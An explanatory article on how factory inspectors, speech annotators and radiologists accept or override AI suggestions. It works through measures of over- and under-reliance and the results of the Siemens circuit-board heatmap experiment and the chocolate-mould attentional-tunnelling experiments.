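# How factory workers and speech annotators rely on AI suggestions

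## Two kinds of work and how reliance is measured

Factories and speech-data projects both employ people to check an AI system's proposals. On a production line, software scores pictures of finished products for defects or suggests what to make next, and an employee decides whether to accept the result. In speech annotation, the work of turning recordings into labelled text, software drafts the transcript and a person corrects it. Any such score, label, plan or draft is an AI suggestion, and a decision that departs from it is an override. Researchers use "reliance" to mean whether workers accept or override suggestions.

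Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and a person can easily have one without the other. A worker can distrust a system and still accept most of its output because the line is moving fast. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure or perceived risk is involved, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

### The inspector's task

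The experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) copied a real inspection job at the electronics maker Siemens, so it gives a fair picture of the work. The worker sees a photograph of a circuit board, a reference picture of a faultless one, and a quality score from the AI between 0 (almost certainly defective) and 100 (almost certainly faultless). The worker looks for missing, wrong or faulty components and chooses "approve" or "reject". Each board took about five seconds.

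The researchers told workers that a score below 90 meant a raised chance of a defect. Counting overrides requires a cutoff like this, which makes approving a board that scored 88 an override. Black-box AI shows only the score, while explainable AI also shows the basis for it, here by colouring the part of the image where the software locates the fault.

### The annotator's task

Speech annotators transcribe words and mark who is speaking and when each stretch of speech starts and stops. On some projects, they also label the emotion in the voice or record disfluencies, meaning "um"s, repeated words and abandoned sentence openings. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text, often supplies a first draft. Correcting that draft is called post-editing. A pre-annotation is a label, such as a speaker's name, that a model fills in before the annotator sees the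 item.

Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues (2026), in *Indic DiarBench*, describe the whole chain for 108 hours of conversation in 22 Indian languages:

1. Several ASR systems transcribe the recording, and annotators receive the results as editable drafts. Using more than one system limits the pull of any single system's mistakes.
2. Professional annotators correct the words, time marks and speaker labels.
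3. They write the text in two forms, one wholly in the Indian script and one with English words in Roman letters.
4. Two or three quality checkers per language go over the result, including the tags for laughter, noise and crying. Overlapping speech often needs several rounds.
5. An in-house expert reviews every file and sends poor ones back.

The annotation interface can be simple. For the dialogues in *MM-Conv* (2026), annotators listened to short pieces of audio, each linked to a text box that ASR had already filled, and edited the text. They watched for errors caused by accent, such as a Spanish speaker's "vase" transcribed as "base". Annotators for the debate corpus *DEBISS* (2026) used a spreadsheet. They corrected words, gave each speaker a separate line where voices mixed, and rejoined sentences that the software had split at pauses, which meant resetting the start and end times.

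Some projects have annotators transcribe without a machine draft. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), 85 professional annotators transcribed recordings verbatim from scratch. The project used software only afterwards, to flag the 10% of segments where the software's output differed most from the human transcript. Reviewers checked a sample of the flagged segments and found minor faults in about 40% of the sample. These flags are also AI suggestions, and someone has to decide whether to trust them.

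### What carries over and what does not

In both jobs, workers can check the AI's suggestion against the evidence in front of them. Inspectors can see the board on the screen, and annotators can hear the recording. A loan officer, by contrast, learns only years later whether a forecast of default was right. An inspector or annotator who accepts a wrong suggestion could usually have caught the error.

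The two jobs require different kinds of answers, though. An inspector has two options, so rejecting a wrong "approve" gives the right answer. An annotator who notices a wrong word still has to find the right one, and may replace one mistake with another. Draft transcripts also mix right and wrong words. On the conversations that Mehendale and colleagues collected, the best of eight systems had a word error rate of 38.8%, a measure defined below. At that rate, hardly any long passage is entirely correct, and annotators accept or override the draft word by word.

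The two tasks also differ in how long checking takes. An inspector can take in a board at a glance, but an annotator has to play the audio. Reading a fluent draft is much quicker than listening, so an annotator in a hurry can easily save time by skipping the audio. Careful correction can be very slow. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports on ten people who corrected ASR drafts in Bambara, a language of Mali that few people write. The audio came in segments averaging 2.2 seconds. Correcting one hour of it took 30 hours of labour in a supervised office and 36 at home, compared with the 3 to 6 hours that professional transcription of English typically takes.

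### Four outcomes

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the worker accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes. Take an AI that is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items, and a worker who overrides 9 of the 90 right suggestions and 6 of the 10 wrong ones:

| | Worker accepts | Worker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion is right (90 items) | 81 correct decisions | 9 wrong decisions (under-reliance) |
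| AI suggestion is wrong (10 items) | 4 wrong decisions (over-reliance) | 6 correct decisions |

Over-reliance is accepting a suggestion that is wrong. Under-reliance is overriding one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right suggestions and overriding the wrong ones, so measuring it takes two rates, one for each. For example, a worker who accepts 90% of right suggestions and overrides 60% of wrong ones both under-relies and over-relies in the same shift. Schoeffer and colleagues use the terms more loosely. They compare totals and speak of under-reliance whenever people accept a smaller share of suggestions than the AI gets right. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 suggestions, this worker accepts 85 and is counted only as under-relying, even though four of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

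Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking, is a possible cause of over-reliance. But over-reliance can occur without this bias, as when a worker checks a board carefully, fails to see a hairline fault, and accepts a wrong "approve". In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) trace two kinds of mistake to automation bias. People miss problems that the system did not flag (omission errors), and they adopt wrong output without examining it (commission errors). An inspector makes an omission error by failing to report a defect, often because the AI gave the board a high score, and a commission error by reporting a defect that is not there, often because the AI gave the board a low score. An annotator makes similar errors by not restoring a spoken word that the draft left out, or by leaving in a word that nobody said.

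### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

The worker in the table accepted 85 suggestions and ended with 87 correct decisions, three fewer than the AI alone. Another worker who accepted 85 could finish with 95 correct by overriding all 10 wrong suggestions and 5 right ones. A third could override 15 right suggestions and finish with 75 correct. A manager who sees only the 85% acceptance rate cannot distinguish between these three workers.

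The spread grows as the AI gets worse. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the range for every combination of AI accuracy and acceptance rate. If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who accept 70% of its suggestions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct. They also propose scoring the quality of reliance by the position within the attainable range. The 87 in our example is 12 points above the bottom of a range from 75 to 95, so the score is 0.6.

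In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Even a combined measure of appropriate reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall gain therefore did not show that explanations helped people catch errors.

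Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, therefore insist on measuring the errors people catch together with the correct output they leave alone. They borrow signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they act. The hit rate H is the share of errors that the person corrects, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct items that the person changes. Sensitivity is

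d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For our worker, H is 0.6 and FA is 0.1, so d′ is about 1.5. That is decent discrimination. The trouble is partly that the worker overrides too readily. Under the usual assumptions of the model, someone with exactly the same d′ who overrode only 2% of right suggestions would catch about 30% of the wrong ones and finish with 91 correct, one better than the AI.

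### When the pair beats the AI

The general condition takes only a few lines. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r_c the override rate on right suggestions and r_w the override rate on wrong ones. A yes-or-no decision comes out correct when the worker accepts a right suggestion or overrides a wrong one, so the accuracy of the pair is

p(1 − r_c) + (1 − p)r_w.

The AI alone achieves p. Subtracting p from the expression shows that the pair does better only if

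(1 − p)r_w > p × r_c,

which is to say that the worker repairs more wrong suggestions than right ones they spoil. Dividing both sides by r_c(1 − p) gives

r_w / r_c > p / (1 − p).

If the worker never overrides a right suggestion, r_c is zero and a single repaired error is enough to improve the result. In the example, r_w / r_c is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and p / (1 − p) is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Because 6 is less than 9, the worker's overrides make the result worse, even though the worker is six times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one.

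The required ratio rises steeply with the AI's accuracy. It has to exceed 2.3 when the AI is 70% accurate and 99 when it is 99% accurate. Overriding at random never helps if the AI beats chance. Schoeffer and colleagues also find that matching the AI's accuracy requires accepting at least 2p − 1 of its suggestions, where p is that accuracy. With a 90% accurate AI, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of suggestions will be less accurate than the AI, however well they choose which ones to override.

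Transcripts need a higher threshold, because an annotator who notices a wrong word may not replace it with the right one. If a share s of the overrides on wrong words gives the correct word, the ratio has to exceed p / [s(1 − p)]. With p at 0.9 and s at two thirds, the threshold rises from 9 to 13.5. These thresholds count every error equally, which a factory may not want to do. A missed defect usually costs more than a needless rejection, so a worker paired with the AI can still be worth paying for even if the pair is less accurate than the AI alone.

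### What the worker thought beforehand

An inspector who approves a board with a score of 97 might have approved it without seeing the score, so the final decision alone doesn't show whether the score persuaded them. Many experimenters therefore ask for a judgement first, then show the AI's answer and let people change their minds. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at items where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the share of these items on which people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as the share on which they don't switch when it is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of over-reliance, counting only cases where the person gives up a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias in much the same way. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour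 cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%.

These designs isolate the influence of the advice, but in the jobs described above, workers see the score or draft from the start. Making people commit first may also anchor them to their own guess. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step design in 20 of their 22 experiments, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Reliance rates from that literature are therefore a weak guide to how an experienced inspector uses a score already on the screen.

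### Scoring the finished work

Plain accuracy flatters an inspector when defects are rare. Senoner and colleagues used 172 faultless boards and 28 defective ones, so approving everything would have been 86% accurate while catching nothing. They report two other measures. The defect detection rate is the share of truly defective items that the inspector rejects. Balanced accuracy averages that share with the share of good items passed:

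balanced accuracy = ½ × (good items passed / all good items + defective items rejected / all defective items).

Suppose an inspector passes 168 of the 172 good boards (97.7%) and rejects 21 of the 28 bad ones (75%). The second percentage is the defect detection rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages, about 86%, while plain accuracy is 94.5%. Approving every board gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

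For transcripts the standard measure is word error rate (WER), which compares a text with a correct reference transcript:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript.

If a speaker says "please put the vase on the table by the door" and the draft reads "please put the base on table by the the door", the draft has one substitution ("base"), one deletion (the "the" before "table") and one insertion (the doubled "the"). That is three errors against ten spoken words, so the WER is 30%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. It also gives the doubled "the" the same weight as the wrong object. The 
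score depends on what the project accepts as correct, which is why Mehendale and colleagues allow an English word in either script. They measure errors in time marks, which do not affect WER, with the diarization error rate. This adds up missed speech, speech detected where there was none, and speech credited to the wrong person.

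## Why inspectors reject correct AI verdicts

Experienced inspectors can be less accurate than the AI they are checking. In the Siemens experiment, workers who saw only a quality score made about 13 mistakes each on 200 circuit boards, while the AI alone made 5. Almost all of the workers' mistakes came from overriding a correct verdict. Another group, who also saw a heatmap marking the suspected fault in colour, made about 3 mistakes each.

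### The experiment in Zug

Senoner and colleagues ran the experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021 and published it in December 2024. They recruited everyone available on one shift, 56 people who knew the products well, and paid them no bonus on top of their wages. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 images, or about 10 seconds each. The images showed four types of board, each with 43 faultless and 7 defective examples, so 28 of the 200 boards were defective.

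The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with the heatmap. Here, a score below 90 counts as a verdict of "defective" and any other score as "faultless".

The software's developers gave it 200 images of faultless boards and no examples of defects. It compared each new board with those images, using a standard measure of image similarity, and turned the result into the score. The heatmap showed areas that looked normal in blue and areas that differed from a faultless board in yellow to red. Software of this kind can find types of defect that nobody anticipated, but dust or a change in the light can lower a good board's score.

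Eight people dropped out of the analysis. Six ran out of time, one approved every board, and one did far worse than the rest of their group. That left 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience:

| | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defect detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
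| Wrong verdicts overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the defect detection rate by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). The difference in speed could easily be due to chance. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 had higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

### What the percentages rest on

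The AI's mistakes can be calculated from its two published rates. It detected 92.9% of the 28 defective boards, so it caught 26 and missed 2. Its balanced accuracy was 95.6%, so it must have passed 169 of the 172 good boards and raised 3 false alarms. Senoner and colleagues' supplement confirms all four counts. The AI was therefore right on 195 boards and wrong on 5, a plain accuracy of 97.5%.

The 22 workers with the score alone overrode the AI's 5 wrong verdicts in 95 of 110 decisions (86.4%), and the 26 workers with heatmaps did so in 126 of 130 (96.9%). These counts come from multiplying out the published percentages and group sizes. The first group therefore accepted wrong verdicts 15 times and the second 4 times, all on the same five boards. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.007), but the test allows only for variation between workers, so the gap might have been quite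 different if the AI had made five other mistakes.

The figures for correct verdicts come from far more decisions than those for wrong verdicts. By the same calculation, workers with the score alone overrode about 279 of 4,290 correct verdicts (6.5%), or 12.7 per worker. Workers with heatmaps overrode about 71 of 5,070 (1.4%), or 2.7 per worker. The paper describes the first group as "3.6 times more likely" to override a correct verdict, and the researchers' article for the World Economic Forum (2023) also puts it at more than three times. The first rate is 4.6 times the second, so the paper's phrase must mean 360% more often.

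### Needless overrides did most of the damage

With an AI that is 97.5% accurate, overrides improve the result only if workers are more than 39 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. The ratio was about 13 (0.864 / 0.065) for workers with the score alone and about 69 (0.969 / 0.014) for workers with heatmaps.

The AI misjudged 5 boards. The average worker with the score alone corrected 4.3 of those mistakes but rejected 12.7 correct verdicts, finishing with 13.4 errors. The average worker with a heatmap corrected 4.8 mistakes, rejected 2.7 correct verdicts and finished with 2.9 errors. Over-reliance on the AI caused few of these errors, about 0.7 per worker with the score alone and 0.2 with a heatmap.

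Many of the needless overrides let defective boards through. Workers with the score alone approved a defective board about 111 times. They accepted a wrong verdict of any kind only 15 times, so in at least 96 of those approvals, more than four per worker, the AI had correctly scored the board below 90. The remaining needless overrides, roughly eight per worker, were good boards with good scores that the worker rejected. These errors are less serious because a second look could rescue the board.

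By the same arithmetic, the heatmap result looks a little less impressive. Workers with heatmaps detected 93.0% of defects, almost the same as the AI's 92.9%. They caught nearly all the defects that the AI missed, but they let through about as many that it had caught. Their advantage over the AI came from passing more of the good boards, about 99.6% compared with 98.3%. A factory that worries mainly about missed defects would have gained almost nothing by paying for the review.

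### Distrust, caution or a score that is hard to check

The workers' answers to a questionnaire give little support to the idea that they overrode correct verdicts because they distrusted the software. On a scale from 1 to 7, workers with the score alone gave an average of 4.9 to the statement that they could trust the system, and workers with heatmaps gave 5.0. Both groups also found the system about equally useful. A survey about trust or usefulness would therefore not have revealed that one group overrode correct verdicts almost five times as often as the other.

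The groups did differ in how they rated the AI's performance compared with their expectations. Workers who saw only the score gave an average rating of 5.0, while those who saw the heatmap gave 6.1, although the AI's verdicts were identical. The difference may be more a result of the needless overrides than a cause of them, since a worker who overrides a correct verdict presumably believes the AI made a mistake.

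Missing a defect is the more serious mistake, so an inspector in doubt has good reason to reject. This caution could explain why workers rejected good boards despite a high score, but it can't explain why they approved defective boards despite a low one.

Senoner and colleagues instead think workers reject correct verdicts because they cannot check a bare score against what they know about the product. A score of 84 doesn't show where the fault is or what it looks like, so the inspector searches a board full of components for five seconds, finds nothing wrong and approves it. With a heatmap, the inspector can look at the coloured patch and see that a component is the wrong way round. If the patch covers only a speck of dust, the inspector can dismiss it. This explanation fits the results, because workers with heatmaps accepted more correct verdicts and overrode more wrong ones.

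But the experiment can't show how much of this benefit came from understanding the AI, because a heatmap also shows people where to look. An arrow drawn by a colleague might have helped just as much. Separating these effects would have required another group of workers who saw marked areas but no score. The distinction matters when the marks are wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory and found that the effect of highlights on errors depended heavily on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate.

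Workers also had little basis for deciding how much weight to give the score. The researchers told them that the AI could make mistakes, but not how rarely it did. The workers could not have known from this that overrides had to be 39 times as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones.

Experience on the production line may have misled the inspectors who overrode correct verdicts. In the experiment, 14% of boards were defective, which is more than inspectors normally see, and 26 of the 29 boards that the AI flagged had a defect. If only 1 board in 100 were defective and the AI's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 93 defective boards and 173 good ones out of 10,000, so only about a third of its flags would be right. An inspector used to such a line would have good reason to doubt the AI's flags, and might have carried that habit into the experiment. This can't fully explain the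 overrides, since workers with heatmaps came from the same factory and overrode few correct verdicts. Some workers may also have overridden the AI to avoid seeming dependent on it, but the questionnaire did not cover that.

### How firm the result is

The design's most important gap is that no group at Siemens worked without AI. The shift had only 56 people, and the researchers wanted as many as possible in the two groups they were comparing. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the score alone helped or hindered the inspectors. Those who saw only the score did worse than the AI, but they might have done even worse with no AI.

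The experiment was small, with 28 people starting in each group, and its comparison of speed covers only those who finished. Five workers who saw only the score ran out of time, compared with one who saw a heatmap. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so it is weak evidence that heatmaps save time. Still, excluding these workers makes the finding of "no difference in speed" less certain.

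Senoner and colleagues reran the analysis with every combination of exclusions. With all 56 workers included, the gains were 8.1 points in balanced accuracy and 11.6 in defect detection, both statistically significant. The least favourable result comes from putting back only the worker who had a heatmap and did exceptionally badly. The gain in balanced accuracy then falls to 6.3 points but remains significant, while the gain in defect detection falls to 8.6 points and is no longer significant.

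Workers with heatmaps had also been at Siemens longer, an average of 15.4 years compared with 11.9 for those without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the effect of heatmaps was slightly larger after adjusting for it and for age, gender and education.

The researchers compared override rates with one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the P-value. They had registered a prediction about right verdicts in advance, but none about wrong ones. Doubling the P-values to make the tests two-sided gives 0.014 for wrong verdicts and 0.022 for right ones, both still below the usual limit of 0.05. The gain in balanced accuracy doesn't depend on this choice, because its confidence interval is well above zero.

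Workers who saw only the score differed widely in how often they overrode correct verdicts. They averaged 13 needless overrides, a rate of 6.5%, but the published test statistic implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 or 10 percentage points. Since no rate can be below zero, some workers must have overridden far more than 13 correct verdicts while many overrode far fewer. Balanced accuracy varied less among workers with heatmaps. Part of the heatmap's benefit may therefore have come from preventing very poor results by a few people, which would matter to a factory deciding whether to change the screen or retrain particular inspectors.

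Senoner and colleagues argue that the high share of defective boards probably had little effect on their findings, because both groups saw the same images. That keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't show that inspectors on a real line, where defects are rarer, would override correct verdicts as often or gain as much from a heatmap.

They also accept that people may trust an explanation too readily. They respond that they measured the final decisions, so the results already include any such bias. This is fair for the five mistakes in this experiment, but a different AI could more often produce a convincing heatmap for a wrong verdict.

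The researchers justify using only heatmaps by saying that heatmaps are standard for images and that other methods of producing them give similar results. They checked the second claim by comparing the heatmaps that three methods produced for chest X-rays, but did not test whether people made the same decisions with each.

### Novices and radiologists

The researchers repeated the circuit-board task online with people who had no experience of the job, and this time they included a group without AI. They recruited 861 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 430 after removing those who dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or clearly did not try. Average balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap, so even the score alone helped these novices considerably. The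 heatmap added 6.3 points (calculated before rounding), close to the 7.7 points it added at Siemens.

Novices who saw only the AI's score overrode 7.1% of its correct verdicts, slightly more than the 6.5% overridden by experienced workers at Siemens. Experience apparently did little to prevent needless overrides when workers couldn't see what the score was based on. However, the experienced workers were much better at catching the AI's mistakes and made far better use of the heatmap. With it, they overrode 1.4% of correct verdicts, while novices overrode 4.8%. Both groups of novices, with and without heatmaps, had much lower balanced accuracy than the AI. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in pay and setting.

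In the companion study, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion. The AI was right on 45 images, missed lesions on 2 and raised 3 false alarms. Heatmaps increased the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% (a gain of 4.7 points, confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). All of that gain came from the AI's correct verdicts, which radiologists accepted 82.1% of the time with heatmaps and 72.4% without. They overrode 50.8% of wrong verdicts with heatmaps and 57.7% without, so heatmaps did not help them catch the AI's mistakes and may have made it slightly harder.

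The table below sets the three experiments side by side. The ratios and the sensitivity d′ are calculations from the average override rates.

| Group | Right verdicts overridden | Wrong verdicts overridden | Ratio | Ratio needed to beat the AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score only | 6.5% | 86.4% | 13 | 39 | 2.6 |
| Siemens workers, heatmap | 1.4% | 96.9% | 69 | 39 | 4.1 |
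| Novices, score only | 7.1% | 65.8% | 9 | 39 | 1.9 |
| Novices, heatmap | 4.8% | 79.1% | 16 | 39 | 2.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 27.6% | 57.7% | 2.1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 17.9% | 50.8% | 2.8 | 9 | 0.9 |

At Siemens, the heatmap greatly improved workers' ability to tell correct AI verdicts from wrong ones (d′), but it hardly changed the radiologists' d′. It mainly made the radiologists more willing to accept whatever the AI proposed, which raised their score because the AI was right 90% of the time.

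The radiologists also show that an override counted as needless can still be reasonable. Their plain accuracy was about 71% with the score and 79% with the heatmap, far below the AI's 90%. But both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI found only 71.4%. The radiologists called a lesion when in doubt, and Senoner and colleagues attribute this to missed lesions being much more harmful than false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, at 83.8% against 82.2%.

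### How unusual the Siemens gain is

Most experiments with explanations have found much smaller benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, compared people who received AI advice with people who received the same kind of advice plus an explanation. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer.

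On the same kind of scale, the heatmap's effect was about 1.0 standard deviation at Siemens, compared with about 0.4 for the novices and 0.5 for the radiologists. The comparison with Haag is approximate because Haag used the plain share of correct decisions and these figures use balanced accuracy. Even so, the Siemens effect is around ten times Haag's average. Haag also treats excluding more than 10% of participants as a possible source of bias, and the Siemens analysis left out 14%. The researchers set their exclusion rules in advance and published the results without those exclusions, which removes much of the concern. A first result from 48 people can still easily overstate the true effect.

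The evidence on heatmaps is also mixed. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, the general name for pictures that mark which parts of an image influenced an AI's answer. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without such maps, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect on at least one measure. When people had to judge the image itself, as inspectors do, the maps usually helped only when the AI was right. The radiologists fit this pattern, but the Siemens workers and the novices do not. However, few of the reviewed studies resemble factory inspection, because only about 9% used experts in the task and most used everyday pictures that anyone can classify.

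Recent work has applied the Siemens idea without repeating its test. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed participants a circuit board with a heatmap and a written explanation from a language model. It measured how well people felt they understood the heatmap and how much they trusted it, but not how often they overrode the AI. The explanation included the accuracy gains from Siemens, which could have raised trust regardless of what the heatmap showed. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes a tool that uses heatmaps to help inspectors accept or reject possible defects in metal parts. Its developers tested 19 detection models on shiny parts and found none consistently reliable, so inspectors who use such tools may face many more wrong verdicts than the five at Siemens.

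The circuit-board task may have suited heatmaps unusually well. Müller cites an earlier review by Fok and Weld, who suggested that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. An inspector can compare the coloured patch with the same spot on the faultless reference board. A radiologist has no such reference, because healthy chests differ, and must still interpret a highlighted shadow on an X-ray.

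## How AI marks change where inspectors look

A box or coloured patch over a suspected fault helps an inspector find that fault, but it can also make them search less thoroughly elsewhere. If the mark is in the wrong place, they may miss a defect they would have found without it. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling and have seen it in radiology, baggage screening and military surveillance. The Siemens results don't show whether it happened there, because Senoner and colleagues did not report how often a heatmap marked the wrong part of a defective board. Müller and colleagues set out to measure attentional tunnelling in two chocolate-factory simulations, published in January 2024.

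### The chocolate task

Each experiment had 30 participants, with an average age of 25, from a pool at TUD Dresden University of Technology. They looked at pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars in three rows, and pressed one key if a bar was faulty and another if all the bars were fine. Two thirds of the moulds had a single small fault.

Before each mould appeared, participants saw the AI's verdict for 1.5 seconds. They then had up to 5 seconds to decide. Everyone judged one block of moulds with the verdict alone and another in which a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". There was no real AI. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often each kind of mistake occurred. They didn't tell participants how accurate the system was.

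The first experiment used six kinds of fault, and participants made errors on 4% of moulds with air bubbles or nuts but 45% of those with fractures. For the second experiment, the researchers used only fractures, filled the mould with copies of a single bar to even out the lighting, and increased each block from 90 moulds to 150.

### Five combinations of verdict and box

An AI can reach the right verdict and still mark the wrong place. The highlight usually comes from a separate program that analyses the AI's decision, and two such programs can mark different areas for the same verdict. Müller and colleagues therefore distinguish five cases:

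| Case | Fault in the mould? | AI verdict | Box | Share of moulds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Faulty | On the fault | 46.7% |
| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Faulty | On an intact bar | 10% |
| Miss | Yes | Okay | None | 10% |
| Correct rejection | No | Okay | None | 23.3% |
| False alarm | No | Faulty | On an intact bar | 10% |

The AI's reported accuracy across both verdicts and highlights was 70%, counting a misplaced highlight as a mistake. The verdict alone was right on 80% of moulds, and 70% of the highlight boxes contained a fault.

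In the block without boxes, the moulds in the misplaced-highlight group looked like correct detections, because each had a fault and a correct verdict of "faulty". The researchers still counted them separately to compare matching sets of moulds with and without boxes.

### What the boxes did to speed and errors

The boxes made people faster and more accurate overall, but much less accurate when the box was in the wrong place. Each cell below gives the result with the verdict alone, then the result in the block with boxes.

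| Case | Experiment 1, seconds | Experiment 1, errors | Experiment 2, seconds | Experiment 2, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 1.6 → 1.1 | 19.3% → 5.0% | 3.2 → 1.2 | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 1.6 → 1.7 | 17.2% → 27.4% | 3.1 → 2.9 | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Miss | 1.6 → 1.5 | 23.3% → 25.9% | 3.2 → 3.0 | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 2.6 → 2.3 | 1.9% → 1.1% | 3.7 → 3.5 | 2.8% → 2.2% |
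| False alarm | 2.9 → 2.4 | 7.9% → 8.1% | 4.1 → 3.1 | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| All moulds | 1.9 → 1.6 | 14.3% → 8.7% | 3.4 → 2.2 | 24.3% → 12.5% |

Correct detections reduced errors and misplaced highlights increased them, and these were the only statistically significant changes. Both effects were more than twice as large in the second experiment, where the faults were harder to see. The first experiment also included blocks with no AI, in which participants made about as many errors as they did with the verdict alone. In that experiment, the AI therefore helped only when it also showed where to look.

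The overall gain depends on how rare misplaced boxes are. The experiments had nearly five correct detections for each misplaced box. If all five cases had been equally common, the boxes would have made almost no difference to the error rate. Based on the second experiment's figures, boxes would do more harm than good on the faulty moulds that the AI caught only if they were misplaced on more than half of them. This is a rough guide, since people would probably start to ignore the boxes well before that point.

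Participants who missed a fault because of a misplaced box were under-relying on the AI. Its verdict of "faulty" was correct, but they checked the box, saw intact chocolate and decided the AI was wrong. Accepting the verdict without looking would have given the right answer in all of these cases.

We worked out override rates from the published errors, as for Siemens. In the second experiment, the boxes cut overrides of correct verdicts from about 24% to 9%, while overrides of wrong verdicts hardly changed (74% without boxes and 71% with them). When an AI is 80% accurate, overriding reduces errors only if people are more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a correct one. Participants were about 3 times as likely without boxes and 8 times as likely with them, so they made more errors than the AI without boxes and fewer with them. Only an eighth of the correct verdicts came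 with misplaced boxes, but these verdicts accounted for about four fifths of the remaining overrides of correct verdicts.

### Where participants looked

An eye tracker recorded participants' gaze, which helps distinguish people who never looked at a fault from those who looked at it but didn't recognise it. The figures below are for the moulds on which the AI's highlight was misplaced.

| | Experiment 1, verdict alone | Experiment 1, with box | Experiment 2, verdict alone | Experiment 2, with box |
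|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent searching the rest of the mould | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Moulds on which participants looked at the fault | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Errors | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |

When the box was misplaced, participants spent about 40% less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. The share of moulds on which they never looked at the fault rose by 10 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. The error rate rose by 10 and 25 points respectively, so most of the extra errors probably came from not looking at the fault.

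The inspectors' total decision time barely changed because they spent some of it examining the empty box. A manager timing the work could not have told that they were searching less thoroughly.

Participants also searched less on false alarms. In the second experiment, they searched the rest of the mould for 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9 and made no more errors than before, because there was no fault to find. But a participant looking at an empty box could not know whether there was a fault elsewhere without searching the other bars.

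Müller and colleagues suggest two reasons why participants stopped early. They may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight, in which case training might help. Or they may have judged that checking 80 other bars was too much work, in which case better highlights would probably help more than training. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. The same problem could arise in speech annotation, where marks on doubtful words might draw attention away from mistakes in unmarked ones.

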